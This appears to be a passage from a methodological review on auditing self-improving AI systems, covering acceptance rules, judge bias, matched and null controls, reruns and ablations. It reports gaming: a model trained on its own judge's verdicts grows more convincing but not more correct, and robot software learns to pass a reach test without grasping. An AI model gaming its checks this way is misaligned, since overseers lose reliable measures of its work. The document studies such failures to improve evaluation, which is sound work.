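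| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | False acceptances in all 30 runs | Real final gain, 2,000 examples | Real final gain, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the candidate with the largest positive gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Population search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Separate significance test at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Error allowance split evenly over all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
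| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

Sun and colleagues' main result is that REUSE cut the share of false acceptances from up to 20.7% to zero. The 20.7% came from the population search, the worst of the alternatives. An ordinary significance test reduced the share to about 2%, but without any guarantee for the run as a whole. Splitting the allowance evenly also produced no false acceptances, but on the smaller set it blocked most of the real gains. REUSE's clearest advantage is that it avoids this loss. It made no false acceptances in about 96 accepted changes, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%, so the proof supports the guarantee more strongly than the experiment does. Nobody has yet shown that REUSE works as well for coding agents, whose benchmarks are usually much smaller.

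Stricter rules brought no benefit in Hu and Tang's planned runs, which suggests caution on that point. One rule chose a candidate on half of a 16-example set and required it to win on the other half too. Loops using this rule finished 1.6 points below those that kept whatever scored higher, a difference within the noise. A fixed significance test did much worse on the question-sorting task, where it lowered the score by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with a larger one. With little data, a strict rule rejects real improvements along with false ones. Developers with few tasks may do better to let the loop choose freely and save their effort for a good final audit, unless they want to claim that each accepted change helped.

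### Graders that share the judge's errors

Fresh tasks offer no protection against a grader that makes the same systematic mistakes as the development judge. Chen and colleagues split the development error into a bias and random noise,

*e(c) = b(c) + ε(c)*,

and write the audit error as *λb(c) + ξ(c)*. The number *λ* measures how much of the judge's bias the audit grader shares. If the remaining error *ξ* averages zero for every version the loop could select, subtracting the true gain from the audited one leaves

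expected overstatement = *λ* × E[*b*(final system) − *b*(initial system)].

In the coding example, suppose the judge's preference for long patches adds 2 points to the average score of version 0 and 8 points to that of the final version, because the loop has been selecting for length. The bias has grown by 6 points. An audit by the same judge (*λ* = 1) therefore overstates the gain by 6 points. An audit that shares half the bias overstates it by 3, and one with unrelated errors does not overstate it. Adding more audit tasks reduces the noise but not the overstatement.

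Using another company's model as the grader doesn't guarantee a low *λ*. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, showed this with a model trained on its own verdicts. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to prefer the kind of answer it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but accuracy stayed at about 0.20 in all three runs. In a control that rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow.

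Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. A Gemma judge accepted 76% of the wrong answers produced before training and 92% of those produced after it. For a Llama judge, the rate rose from 48% to 57%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55%. All of these judges responded to how plausible an answer looked, and training had made the wrong answers more plausible.

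Zhou found a way to make the judge accept fewer wrong answers without an answer key. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. Its own mistakes then mattered only when it independently reached the same wrong answer. This method works for problems with a definite answer that the judge can usually find, but is harder to apply to an essay or a research plan.

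Zhou's gap between pass rate and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. He made the model answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left room for a large gap. When the model could reason, it got 76% to 88% of the problems right, and the gap shrank to between 0.09 and 0.13. Biased judges are therefore most dangerous on tasks that a system still mostly fails.

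Researchers disagree about another possible bias, a model's preference for its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared eight models as judges of medical answers and found that each ranked its own answers higher, by 1.22 places on average. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found a raw preference, but it disappeared after the analysis adjusted for the quality of the work and for two judges that gave nearly everything high marks. The studies used different tasks and measures, so neither result establishes whether a particular judge will favor its own work.

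Developers can check the grader by comparing its judgments of outputs from the end of the run with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the grader's, such as executable tests, expert ratings or a fixed set of labelled examples. Rescoring the outputs without a suspect grader can also help. Chen and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine evolved a system for writing proofs, which was scored by a panel that included a grader evolved in the same loop. Without that grader, the system scored 4.03 and a version designed by people scored 4.08, so the evolved system's apparent lead disappeared.

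### Passing every test and missing the goal

A grader can also be wrong when it is a program checking physical measurements. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, let coding agents rewrite the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The target task, putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, takes about fifteen steps. A proposed change had to fix a recorded failure in a replay, then pass comparisons with the old version on fresh scenes and on a held-out task. The agents' changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

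Part of the trouble came from what the tests measured. For much of the run, the evaluator treated a target as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The software learned to park the robot so that the target was exactly on the sphere's surface, where it passed the reach test but then failed to grasp the target. The comparisons were also noisy, and nearly half of the differences between old and new versions disappeared when Wang repeated the trials. The rule accepted about two dozen changes based on replays of failures the agent had already seen, because the old version did so well on the fresh scenes that the rule required no further improvement there.

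Real improvements could also have almost no effect on the complete task. Wang expresses the effect of improving step *j* as

Δ*S* = *π<sub>j</sub>* × Δ*p<sub>j</sub>* × (chance of completing all later steps),

where *S* is the chance of completing the task, *π<sub>j</sub>* is the chance of reaching step *j*, and Δ*p<sub>j</sub>* is the improvement in that step. If the robot reaches the grasp in 4% of attempts and completes the remaining steps in 10% of those where it grasps the object, raising the success of the grasp from 50% to 80% adds 0.04 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about one success in 800 attempts. In round 118 a better grasp won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, including the held-out task, and the robot then went five rounds without completing anything.

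Counting completed tasks could also be misleading. The robot sometimes succeeded at a simpler task, putting an object in the sink, but mostly because it dropped the object and the object happened to fall in.

This was one long run without a control group. Wang moved the agents to a different model partway through and later raised that model's reasoning effort. People also made 113 repairs to the testing harness, about two for every accepted change from the agents. The report can't show that self-improving robots will fail in general, and Wang found that agents could sometimes discover and supply a missing ability, such as searching for an object out of view. But it does show why an audit of a long task should use complete attempts at that task and check that the robot carried out the intended steps.

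## Giving the comparison run the same resources

An audit of the invented coding agent found that it fixed 31 fresh bugs before the loop and 42 after it. Between those two tests, its developers paid for ten rounds of proposals and 1,100 attempts at the development bugs. A matched control gets the same resources and conditions but lacks the ingredient being tested. It shows whether the same money, computing and attempts would have produced the gain without self-improvement.

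### What extra attempts can buy

The simplest alternative is to leave the system alone and let it try each task several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, the chance of solving a task in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

For *p* = 0.2 and *N* = 10 this is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 0.89. A system that solves 20% of tasks per attempt therefore solves 89% in ten attempts, without any improvement to the system. Researchers call making repeated attempts like this best-of-*N* sampling. If a loop tripled the success rate to 60% but the new system used ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on each task, it would still solve fewer tasks than the original system does in ten attempts.

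The figure of 89% assumes that every task has a 20% chance of success. In practice, some tasks are easy and others are beyond the system's ability. If half the tasks have a 40% chance and the other half have no chance, the average is still 20%, but ten attempts at each task solve just under 50% of them.

A weaker checker lowers the result further. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and suppose it accepts every right one. It then accepts an attempt with probability *q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If the system submits the first accepted attempt, its chance of solving the task is

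(*p*/*q*) × [1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

With ten attempts at *p* = 0.2, a checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten lowers the success rate from 89% to 69%, and one that accepts half of wrong answers lowers it to 33%. More attempts hardly help, because the success rate cannot exceed *p*/*q*, which is 71% for the first checker.

The control must also use a checker that is available in normal use. For the coding agent, this could be the project's existing tests, but not the hidden tests that decide the audit score.

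### Choosing the control

Chen and colleagues name three controls with equal budgets: repeated sampling, a fixed improver that makes the same number of proposals, and a larger search with the initial system. Human engineers could also serve as a control.

A second run with a fixed improver matters when a loop can rewrite its own improver. This run keeps the original improver and lets it make as many proposals as the first run did. If both runs end at 42 bugs, there is no sign that rewriting the improver helped. Comparing an early improver directly with a late one is a separate experiment.

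A larger search can simply mean trying different prompts, sampling settings and tools, then keeping the best. Developers often neglect to do this for the control, and a badly configured control makes any change look good. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on training language models to reason. In most of them, the reported score of the untrained model was well below the official figure, so it was unclear how much the training had added.

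Giving engineers the same amount of time as the loop is the most expensive control and the hardest to make fair. The engineers need the same failure logs and development bugs as the loop, and they must not see the audit. The plan must specify whether they may use the language model. If they may, the experiment compares the loop with the way most teams would actually do the work. An engineer who has already improved version 0 can't forget what they learned, so each repeat needs a new person. The hours that people spent building and repairing the loop should count toward the loop's total.

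### Matching one resource leaves others unequal

No single budget captures everything a run consumes.

| Resource held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Their price, if the runs use different models, and the number of proposals they pay for |
| Training compute | The cost of producing the training data and of testing saved versions |
| Proposals | The length of each proposal and the cost of testing it |
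| Evaluator calls | What each call reveals, from a bare pass or fail to a full failure log |
| Wall-clock time | The number of machines working in parallel |
| Human repairs | The skill and hours behind each repair |

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gave each of three search methods $20 per problem. Two finished in one to three hours, and the third took about ten. Equal spending makes this a fair comparison for a team short of money, but not for one with a deadline. It makes sense to match the resource that is scarce in the intended use and report the others.

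The coding loop uses its 1,100 development attempts once, while retries use extra attempts on every bug. If version 0 had those 1,100 attempts as retries, it would get eleven extra tries at each of the 100 audit bugs, but only one extra try for every 91 bugs on a job of 100,000. The loop may therefore be worth running for a large job but not for a small one. Pu and colleagues recommend matching the budgets of the runs being compared and accounting for total costs separately, which makes this difference visible.

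A trained system can also score higher by answering more often. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that training may turn abstentions into confident answers. Counting abstentions and wrong answers separately for both systems shows whether this has happened.

### Null controls

A null control runs the whole loop but makes its feedback or its proposals uninformative. Any gain that remains must have another source.

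For the coding agent, the developers could give the improver failure logs from an unrelated program and change nothing else. Suppose the agent fixes 11 more fresh bugs on average after the real loop, and 7 more after the loop with the wrong logs. The gain of 7 is a real improvement, but it doesn't depend on the agent's own logs. A capable model may well add a string-replacement tool without reading any logs, because it already knows what coding agents need. Only about 4 of the 11 bugs can be attributed to learning from the agent's own failures.

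Alternatively, the improver could propose only changes that can't help, such as rewording comments that the agent never reads. Any rise in the development score is then a false gain.

These controls remove different information, so the developers have to say which they used. Accepting or rejecting changes by coin toss would instead test whether it matters which changes are accepted.

### When random rewards raise the score

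One null control comes from ordinary training rather than a self-improving loop. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with increasingly poor ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

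| What earned the reward | Gain after 300 training steps, in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A researcher who had tested only their own reward design could have credited it with a gain that random rewards nearly matched.

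The effect depended heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight other models. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly scored about the same or worse after training with spurious rewards. Even the original model gained much less from the poor rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. Its score changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards clearly did better.

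A habit the model already had is part of the explanation. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%. Simply making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its score by 15.0 points, about half the gain from training on correct answers. A tuned prompt would therefore have been a demanding control for this experiment. The same opening sentence lowered one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

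It is less clear how random rewards can strengthen a habit. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so random rewards should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that a cap on how far one update can raise a word's probability favours whatever the model already tends to do. With a cap of 20%, a word with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while a word with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a problem with two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while a standard older method did not.

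### Disputes over the explanation

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gains but attributed them to leaked test questions. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, both rates were zero. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the results worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also concludes, from an analysis of the model's internal layers, that such training triggers recall of memorised answers.

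Wu and colleagues also found a faulty baseline. Qwen's base model had never learned the chat format used in the test, and its score dropped sharply when it had to use that format. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the performance the model already had without the format.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs, random rewards often helped without the cap and could hurt with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues' account predicts. Without the cap, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, though training collapsed around step 150. A smaller Qwen model, which may have seen the same leaked questions, did not improve in the same way. They conclude that random rewards help only strong models.

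Their evidence against the leak is weaker than it looks, because they state that the Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500. Leaked questions could still be necessary for the effect, even if they aren't sufficient. But Shao and colleagues' account of the cap also has problems, since their own runs without it varied a lot between random seeds. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify a broader condition, finding that surprising results of this kind depend on whether the model could already solve the task within several attempts, as measured by its best-of-*N* score with a perfect checker.

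The random-reward control is useful even though the cause of its gain is unsettled. A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so a 21-point gain on this model and test can't be evidence that a training signal taught the model any mathematics. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, gives a similar warning and recommends that researchers test their methods on several model families. Developers who train Qwen on its own judgments need a random-reward run before they credit those judgments for a gain.

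### Simple search against code evolution

Gideoni and colleagues tested another explanation, that plain search does as well as an elaborate loop. They studied code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model uses the better or more varied ones to produce the next generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to an agent's own code.

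The two baselines are very simple. Random sampling generates many separate programs with the model and keeps the best. The sequential version generates a batch, then prompts the model with a random selection of the programs that ran without errors to produce another batch. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs as starting points for new ones.

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolution system, on four of nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. The sequential version, which builds on earlier programs, did so on six. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contests in optimisation, with 50 programs per method. In ten machine-learning competitions with 24 hours each, the sequential version matched or beat the specialised system AIDE on six, but random sampling did so on only two. Building on earlier programs therefore seems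 to help in some fields, even where choosing the best ones to build on adds little.

Their fourth test is the closest to self-improvement. The methods had to design agents, which here were programs that combine several calls to a small model to answer competition mathematics questions. On the test set, every automatically designed agent did worse than asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer. After ten fresh evaluations of the winning designs, ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of beating the design from random sampling.

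Details unrelated to evolution made a large difference. ShinkaEvolve found the best known result for a circle-packing problem in all three runs when the prompt included an expert's hints, but in only one of three runs without them. On another problem, the search methods had improved a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all of them reached 0.3482 after people reformulated the problem. A matched control therefore needs the same prompt, starting program and problem statement as well as the same budget.

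Gideoni and colleagues seem unlikely to have treated ShinkaEvolve unfairly, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed it, and one of its developers helped with the runs. But they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so some wins on either side may be luck. Trials at $20 also don't show that simple search keeps up at every budget. On one geometry problem, both baselines reached 438, while Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had reached 593 with an unknown and probably much larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite a later paper by Tsoukalas and others, including some of AlphaEvolve's developers. In its experiments, which cost hundreds of dollars each, a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

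### Running the loop again

If a loop and its control are each run only once, the difference between their results may be due to luck. Only rerunning the whole loop shows how much the systems it produces vary, so re-testing the two finished systems is not enough.

Let *σ*<sub>run</sub> be the spread (standard deviation) between the true abilities of the products of different runs, and *σ*<sub>test</sub> the spread between repeated tests of one product. With *n* runs and *m* tests of each product, the standard error of the average is

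√(*σ*<sub>run</sub>²/*n* + *σ*<sub>test</sub>²/(*nm*)).

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points between runs and 3 points between repeat tests of the same product. Testing one run's product ten times then gives a standard error of 4.1 points, while testing the products of ten runs once each gives 1.6. Developers can't get the standard error below 4 points by re-testing one product. Of the 90 self-described self-improvement studies that Chen and colleagues coded, only 22% audited two or more reruns.

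The number of runs depends on the gain the researchers want to detect. If each arm of the comparison has *n* runs with total spread *s*, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain *d* with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the gain must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 2 × 2.8² × (*s*/*d*)² ≈ 16 × (*s*/*d*)².

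Detecting a gain of 5 points when the spread is 4 points therefore takes 16 × (4/5)², or about ten runs per arm. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many, about 41 per arm. With only ten runs per arm, the researchers need about one more in each, because they must estimate the spread from the same few runs.

Real spreads can be larger. The MedForge-RSI configuration whose best score failed to repeat had a spread of 6.7 points across three runs. If that estimate is accurate, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 29 runs per arm.

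Researchers can reduce the number of runs needed by pairing them, for example by giving run 1 of the loop and run 1 of the control the same sequence of development tasks. Chance then affects both runs in partly the same way, and researchers can analyse the differences within pairs. A correlation of 0.5 between paired runs roughly halves the number needed. Reruns also take less compute with shorter loops or smaller models, but the claim must then be about the shorter loop or smaller model.

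### When there is money for only one run

One run can support a claim about the system it produced, provided the developers give a margin of error that accounts for which bugs were chosen for the test. But one run isn't enough for them to claim that the loop typically leads to 11 more fixed bugs, or that it beats a control they also ran once.

A single run is enough to establish some results. If a program finds a denser way to pack circles, anyone can check the packing, however lucky the search was. Gideoni and colleagues similarly note that a discovery may be valuable even if the method behind it is no better than a simpler one. But a developer who wants credit for the method still has to rerun the method.

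If the developers can't repeat the full run, they can do several small runs to roughly estimate how much results vary. They can also start several copies from a version saved halfway through the large run. This shows how much luck affects the second half, but not the first, which all the copies share. If the small runs vary by 6 points and the large run gained 5, the developers should report the gain as the result of one run and say that the average gain is unknown.

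## Finding which component produced the gain

If the hypothetical coding agent beats every matched control, its developers know that the loop was worth the money, but not which of its many components produced the 11-bug gain. An ablation repeats the experiment with one component removed or frozen. If the gain shrinks, that component mattered, at least in combination with the others.

### How to run an ablation

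The developers start by listing everything that could have contributed to the gain. The finished agent contains a string-replacement tool, a retry routine and new instructions. The loop that produced it used failure logs, an improver, a rule for keeping edits, a language model and perhaps some help from people. The developers can measure the tool's effect on the finished agent in an afternoon by deleting the tool and retesting the agent, but they have to rerun all ten rounds without the failure logs to measure what the logs contributed.

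They then remove one item, or freeze it if the loop can't work without it. For example, they can keep the improver at its original version for the whole run.

After removing a component, researchers need to correct the agent's instructions and give the reduced system as much tuning as the full system received. If the instructions still mention a deleted tool, the agent will waste steps trying to call it, and its score will fall even if the tool was useless.

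Finally, the reduced version gets the same budget and number of runs as the full one. Removing an expensive step saves money, so the plan should specify how the reduced version may spend it, for instance on extra attempts.

### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

A is the string-replacement tool, and B is a check that restores any file the agent has damaged. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of bugs fixed.

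| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 40 | 48 |
| With A | 50 | 52 |

A and B were the only changes to the agent, and together they raised its score by 12 points. Removing A from the full agent lowers the score by 4 points and removing B lowers it by 2, which adds up to only half the gain. The drops are small because A and B prevent much of the same damage, so removing one leaves the other still preventing it. Adding each part on its own overstates their combined effect for the same reason, since A alone adds 10 points and B alone adds 8, for a total of 18.

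The interaction measures how far the parts depart from simple addition:

*S*<sub>AB</sub> − *S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub> + *S*<sub>0</sub> = 52 − 50 − 48 + 40 = −6.

A negative value means that the parts overlap, and a positive one means that each makes the other more useful. Suppose instead that A writes five candidate patches and B picks the best. Neither helps alone, so the system might score 40 with neither part, 40 with just one, and 52 with both. Removing either part then lowers the score by 12 points, and the two losses add up to twice the gain.

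When parts interact, there is no single answer to how many points each one contributed. One convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. In the table, A adds 10 points if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, for an average of 7. B averages 5, and the two averages sum to the total gain of 12. This method divides the credit fairly but hides the overlap between A and B, so developers should also publish all four scores.

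### When to test every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of components. With *k* components that are either present or absent, it needs 2<sup>*k*</sup> conditions, which is 4 for two components, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten.

Interactions also take more runs to detect than differences between two conditions. An interaction combines four averages, so with *n* runs of each condition and a standard deviation of *s* across runs, its standard error is 2*s*/√*n*, which is √2 times that of a difference between two conditions. If the standard deviation is 4 points, detecting a 6-point interaction with 80% probability takes about 14 runs of each of the four conditions, or 56 in all. Detecting a 6-point difference between two conditions with the same probability takes about 7 runs of each, or 14 in all.

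The full design, which tests every combination of components, is worth running when there are only two or three components, the claim depends on one of them, and there is some reason to expect their effects to overlap. It is often practical for a finished agent, since developers only have to switch parts off and retest. For whole loops, developers can compromise by testing only the bare system, the full system, each component alone, and the full system minus each component. This takes 2*k* + 2 conditions for *k* components, or 12 for five. If the losses from removing each component add up to much more or much less than the total gain, the components interact, and developers can run the full design on the pairs they suspect.

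### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ablated a whole loop. The loop, in which coding agents edit their own code, draws parents from its archive of earlier agents at random, with weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *α* is the agent's benchmark score and *n* is the number of working children it already has. With equal numbers of children, an agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%. An agent with many children gradually gives way to others.

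To save money, the loop tests each child on 10 tasks first, then on 50 more if it shows basic ability, and gives only the strongest SWE-bench agents a 200-task test. The rise from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified was measured on a subset that also guided the search, so it is not an audit. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller.

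Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced ones, each on the search tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-modification: the original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the loop keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy: the loop keeps the archive but always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

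The version without self-modification still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore didn't need agents that edit themselves. The remaining 11 and 10 points are the evidence that self-modification helped.

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all of the gain, but this ablation changed two things at once. The loop lost its older agents, and it had to build on the latest one even if that agent was worse than its parent. The greedy version, which always builds on the best agent, helps to separate these effects. It recovered about 16 points on each benchmark. Also building on weaker agents, which is the more unusual idea, accounts for the other 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

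Zhang and colleagues did not report a run with both self-modification and the archive removed, so one cell of the factorial table is empty. We can still estimate a lower bound on the interaction. The best agent in the missing run should score at least 20% on SWE-bench, because the starting agent already does. The interaction is then at least 50 − 39 − 23 + 20, or 8 points, and the same calculation gives at least 10 points on Polyglot. At face value, self-modification and the archive each add more when the other is present. This is plausible, since an agent that edits itself can also damage itself, and the archive lets the loop return to an earlier version.

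It is less clear how reliable these values are. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point loss without self-modification looks larger than chance variation between runs. But that loss is five tasks out of 50, and Zhang and colleagues reported no repeats of the reduced versions. Li and colleagues, who analysed the published results without rerunning the experiments, conclude that both components contribute. They also point to two agents that tried to add the same feature, finer-grained editing, and scored 23.3% and 40.5%. The result of a single run may therefore depend heavily on whether an agent happens to implement a feature well.

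The budgets also differed. Every version had 80 iterations, but a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost $10,000. The cheaper loops could have run about twice as long for the same money. Gains without self-modification tapered off early, so more iterations might not have helped much, but this hasn't been tested. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that a run with a frozen improver can't replace a same-start comparison.

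Later systems changed parts that Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model shows how an ablation can overturn the explanation for a real result, although the model doesn't improve itself. The model, from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, solves ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Sapient reported that the model scored 41% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters. Sapient credited a brain-inspired architecture, in which a slow module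 plans and a fast module works out the details.

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, first tested HRM on 100 hidden tasks. It scored 32%, so much of the performance was real. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, with the same number of parameters. The score fell by only about 5 points. ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer, and the original model used more compute, so the architecture itself may contribute even less than 5 points.

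An outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for refinement mattered far more. One refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but run with only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Switching refinement off only in the finished model would therefore have made the loop look much less important than it was.

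The training data mattered as well. Sapient had trained the model on 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks, for which it used the worked examples but not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained the model on only the 400 evaluation tasks, again without the test answers, it still scored 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from learning the particular tasks in the evaluation. This is probably right, but training on some of the 400 tasks could still have improved the model's performance on others. A stricter test would train a separate model on each task, which ARC Prize did not have time to do.

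The Tiny Recursive Model, a later model by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, supports the conclusion about architecture. It keeps the refinement but drops the two-module hierarchy, and its single network of about 7 million parameters scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. To find out what produces this model's performance, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the effects of its architecture, test-time computing and task-specific assumptions in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*.

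### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) describes AI agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results through a forum and a leaderboard.

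The score combines several benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculates the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline),

and then takes the geometric mean, so a method that leaves one benchmark unimproved gets nothing. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. The people could not test and revise their ideas, however, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

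To find out which parts of the set-up mattered, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reran the search on sycophancy with parts removed.

| Set-up | Gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Everything available | 23.3% |
| No shared forum | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a saved literature review | 29.4% |
| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |

They ran each set-up only once, and they state that repeats of a single set-up varied by more than the gaps between set-ups. They call the ordering suggestive, but even that may overstate the evidence. If the results show that the forum added 6 points, they also show that internet access took 6 points away. If the standard deviation between runs were 9 points, detecting a 6-point difference would take about 36 runs of each set-up. These results can't support a decision about which parts to keep, though the held-out results for the ten faults don't depend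 on them.

Another ablation restricted the training methods that the agents could propose. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the best score was 4.5% when agents could build their own data and 6.0% when they could use only public data. Allowing one more technique, which trains the model towards its own better answers, raised the score with self-built data from 4.5% to 18.7%. With no restrictions, it was 26.4%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that the training objective matters more than the data. The jump is large enough to make the objective's importance believable, even with one run per condition. But they compared the two kinds of data only under supervised fine-tuning, and they suspect that self-built data becomes useful once the method can exploit it. Testing for that interaction requires also running the better method with public data, which they did not do.

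The number of benchmarks made a clearer difference. When the agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 11.9% on one related benchmark and closed only 2.0% of it on another. Three larger teams, each scored on a different jailbreak benchmark, also made almost no progress on average on the tests they hadn't worked on.

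### Ingredients that nobody listed

An ablation can test only the components that developers list, and they tend to leave out their own help. Suppose the coding agent's harness crashes on long test logs, and an engineer fixes it in round four. The final agent fixes 42 audit bugs, while version 0 fixes 31 in the old harness and 34 in the repaired one. The loop then accounts for at most 8 of the 11 extra fixes. Its share may be smaller still, because readable logs could also have helped the improver find better changes. To measure what the loop does alone, the developers would have to rerun it from version 0 with the repair in place and no further help.

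Some loops need many repairs, as Wang's simulated kitchen robot did. The log of deviations should list every repair and label it as maintenance or advice. Restarting a crashed simulator is maintenance, but changing the code so that the robot grips jars from the side is advice, because it adds knowledge about the task.

A better base model can have as much effect as the whole loop. In the Polyglot experiment, the agents solved tasks using OpenAI's o3-mini, and 80 iterations of the loop raised their full-benchmark score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The unmodified starting agent scored 32.0% when it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that the agents had used to edit their code.

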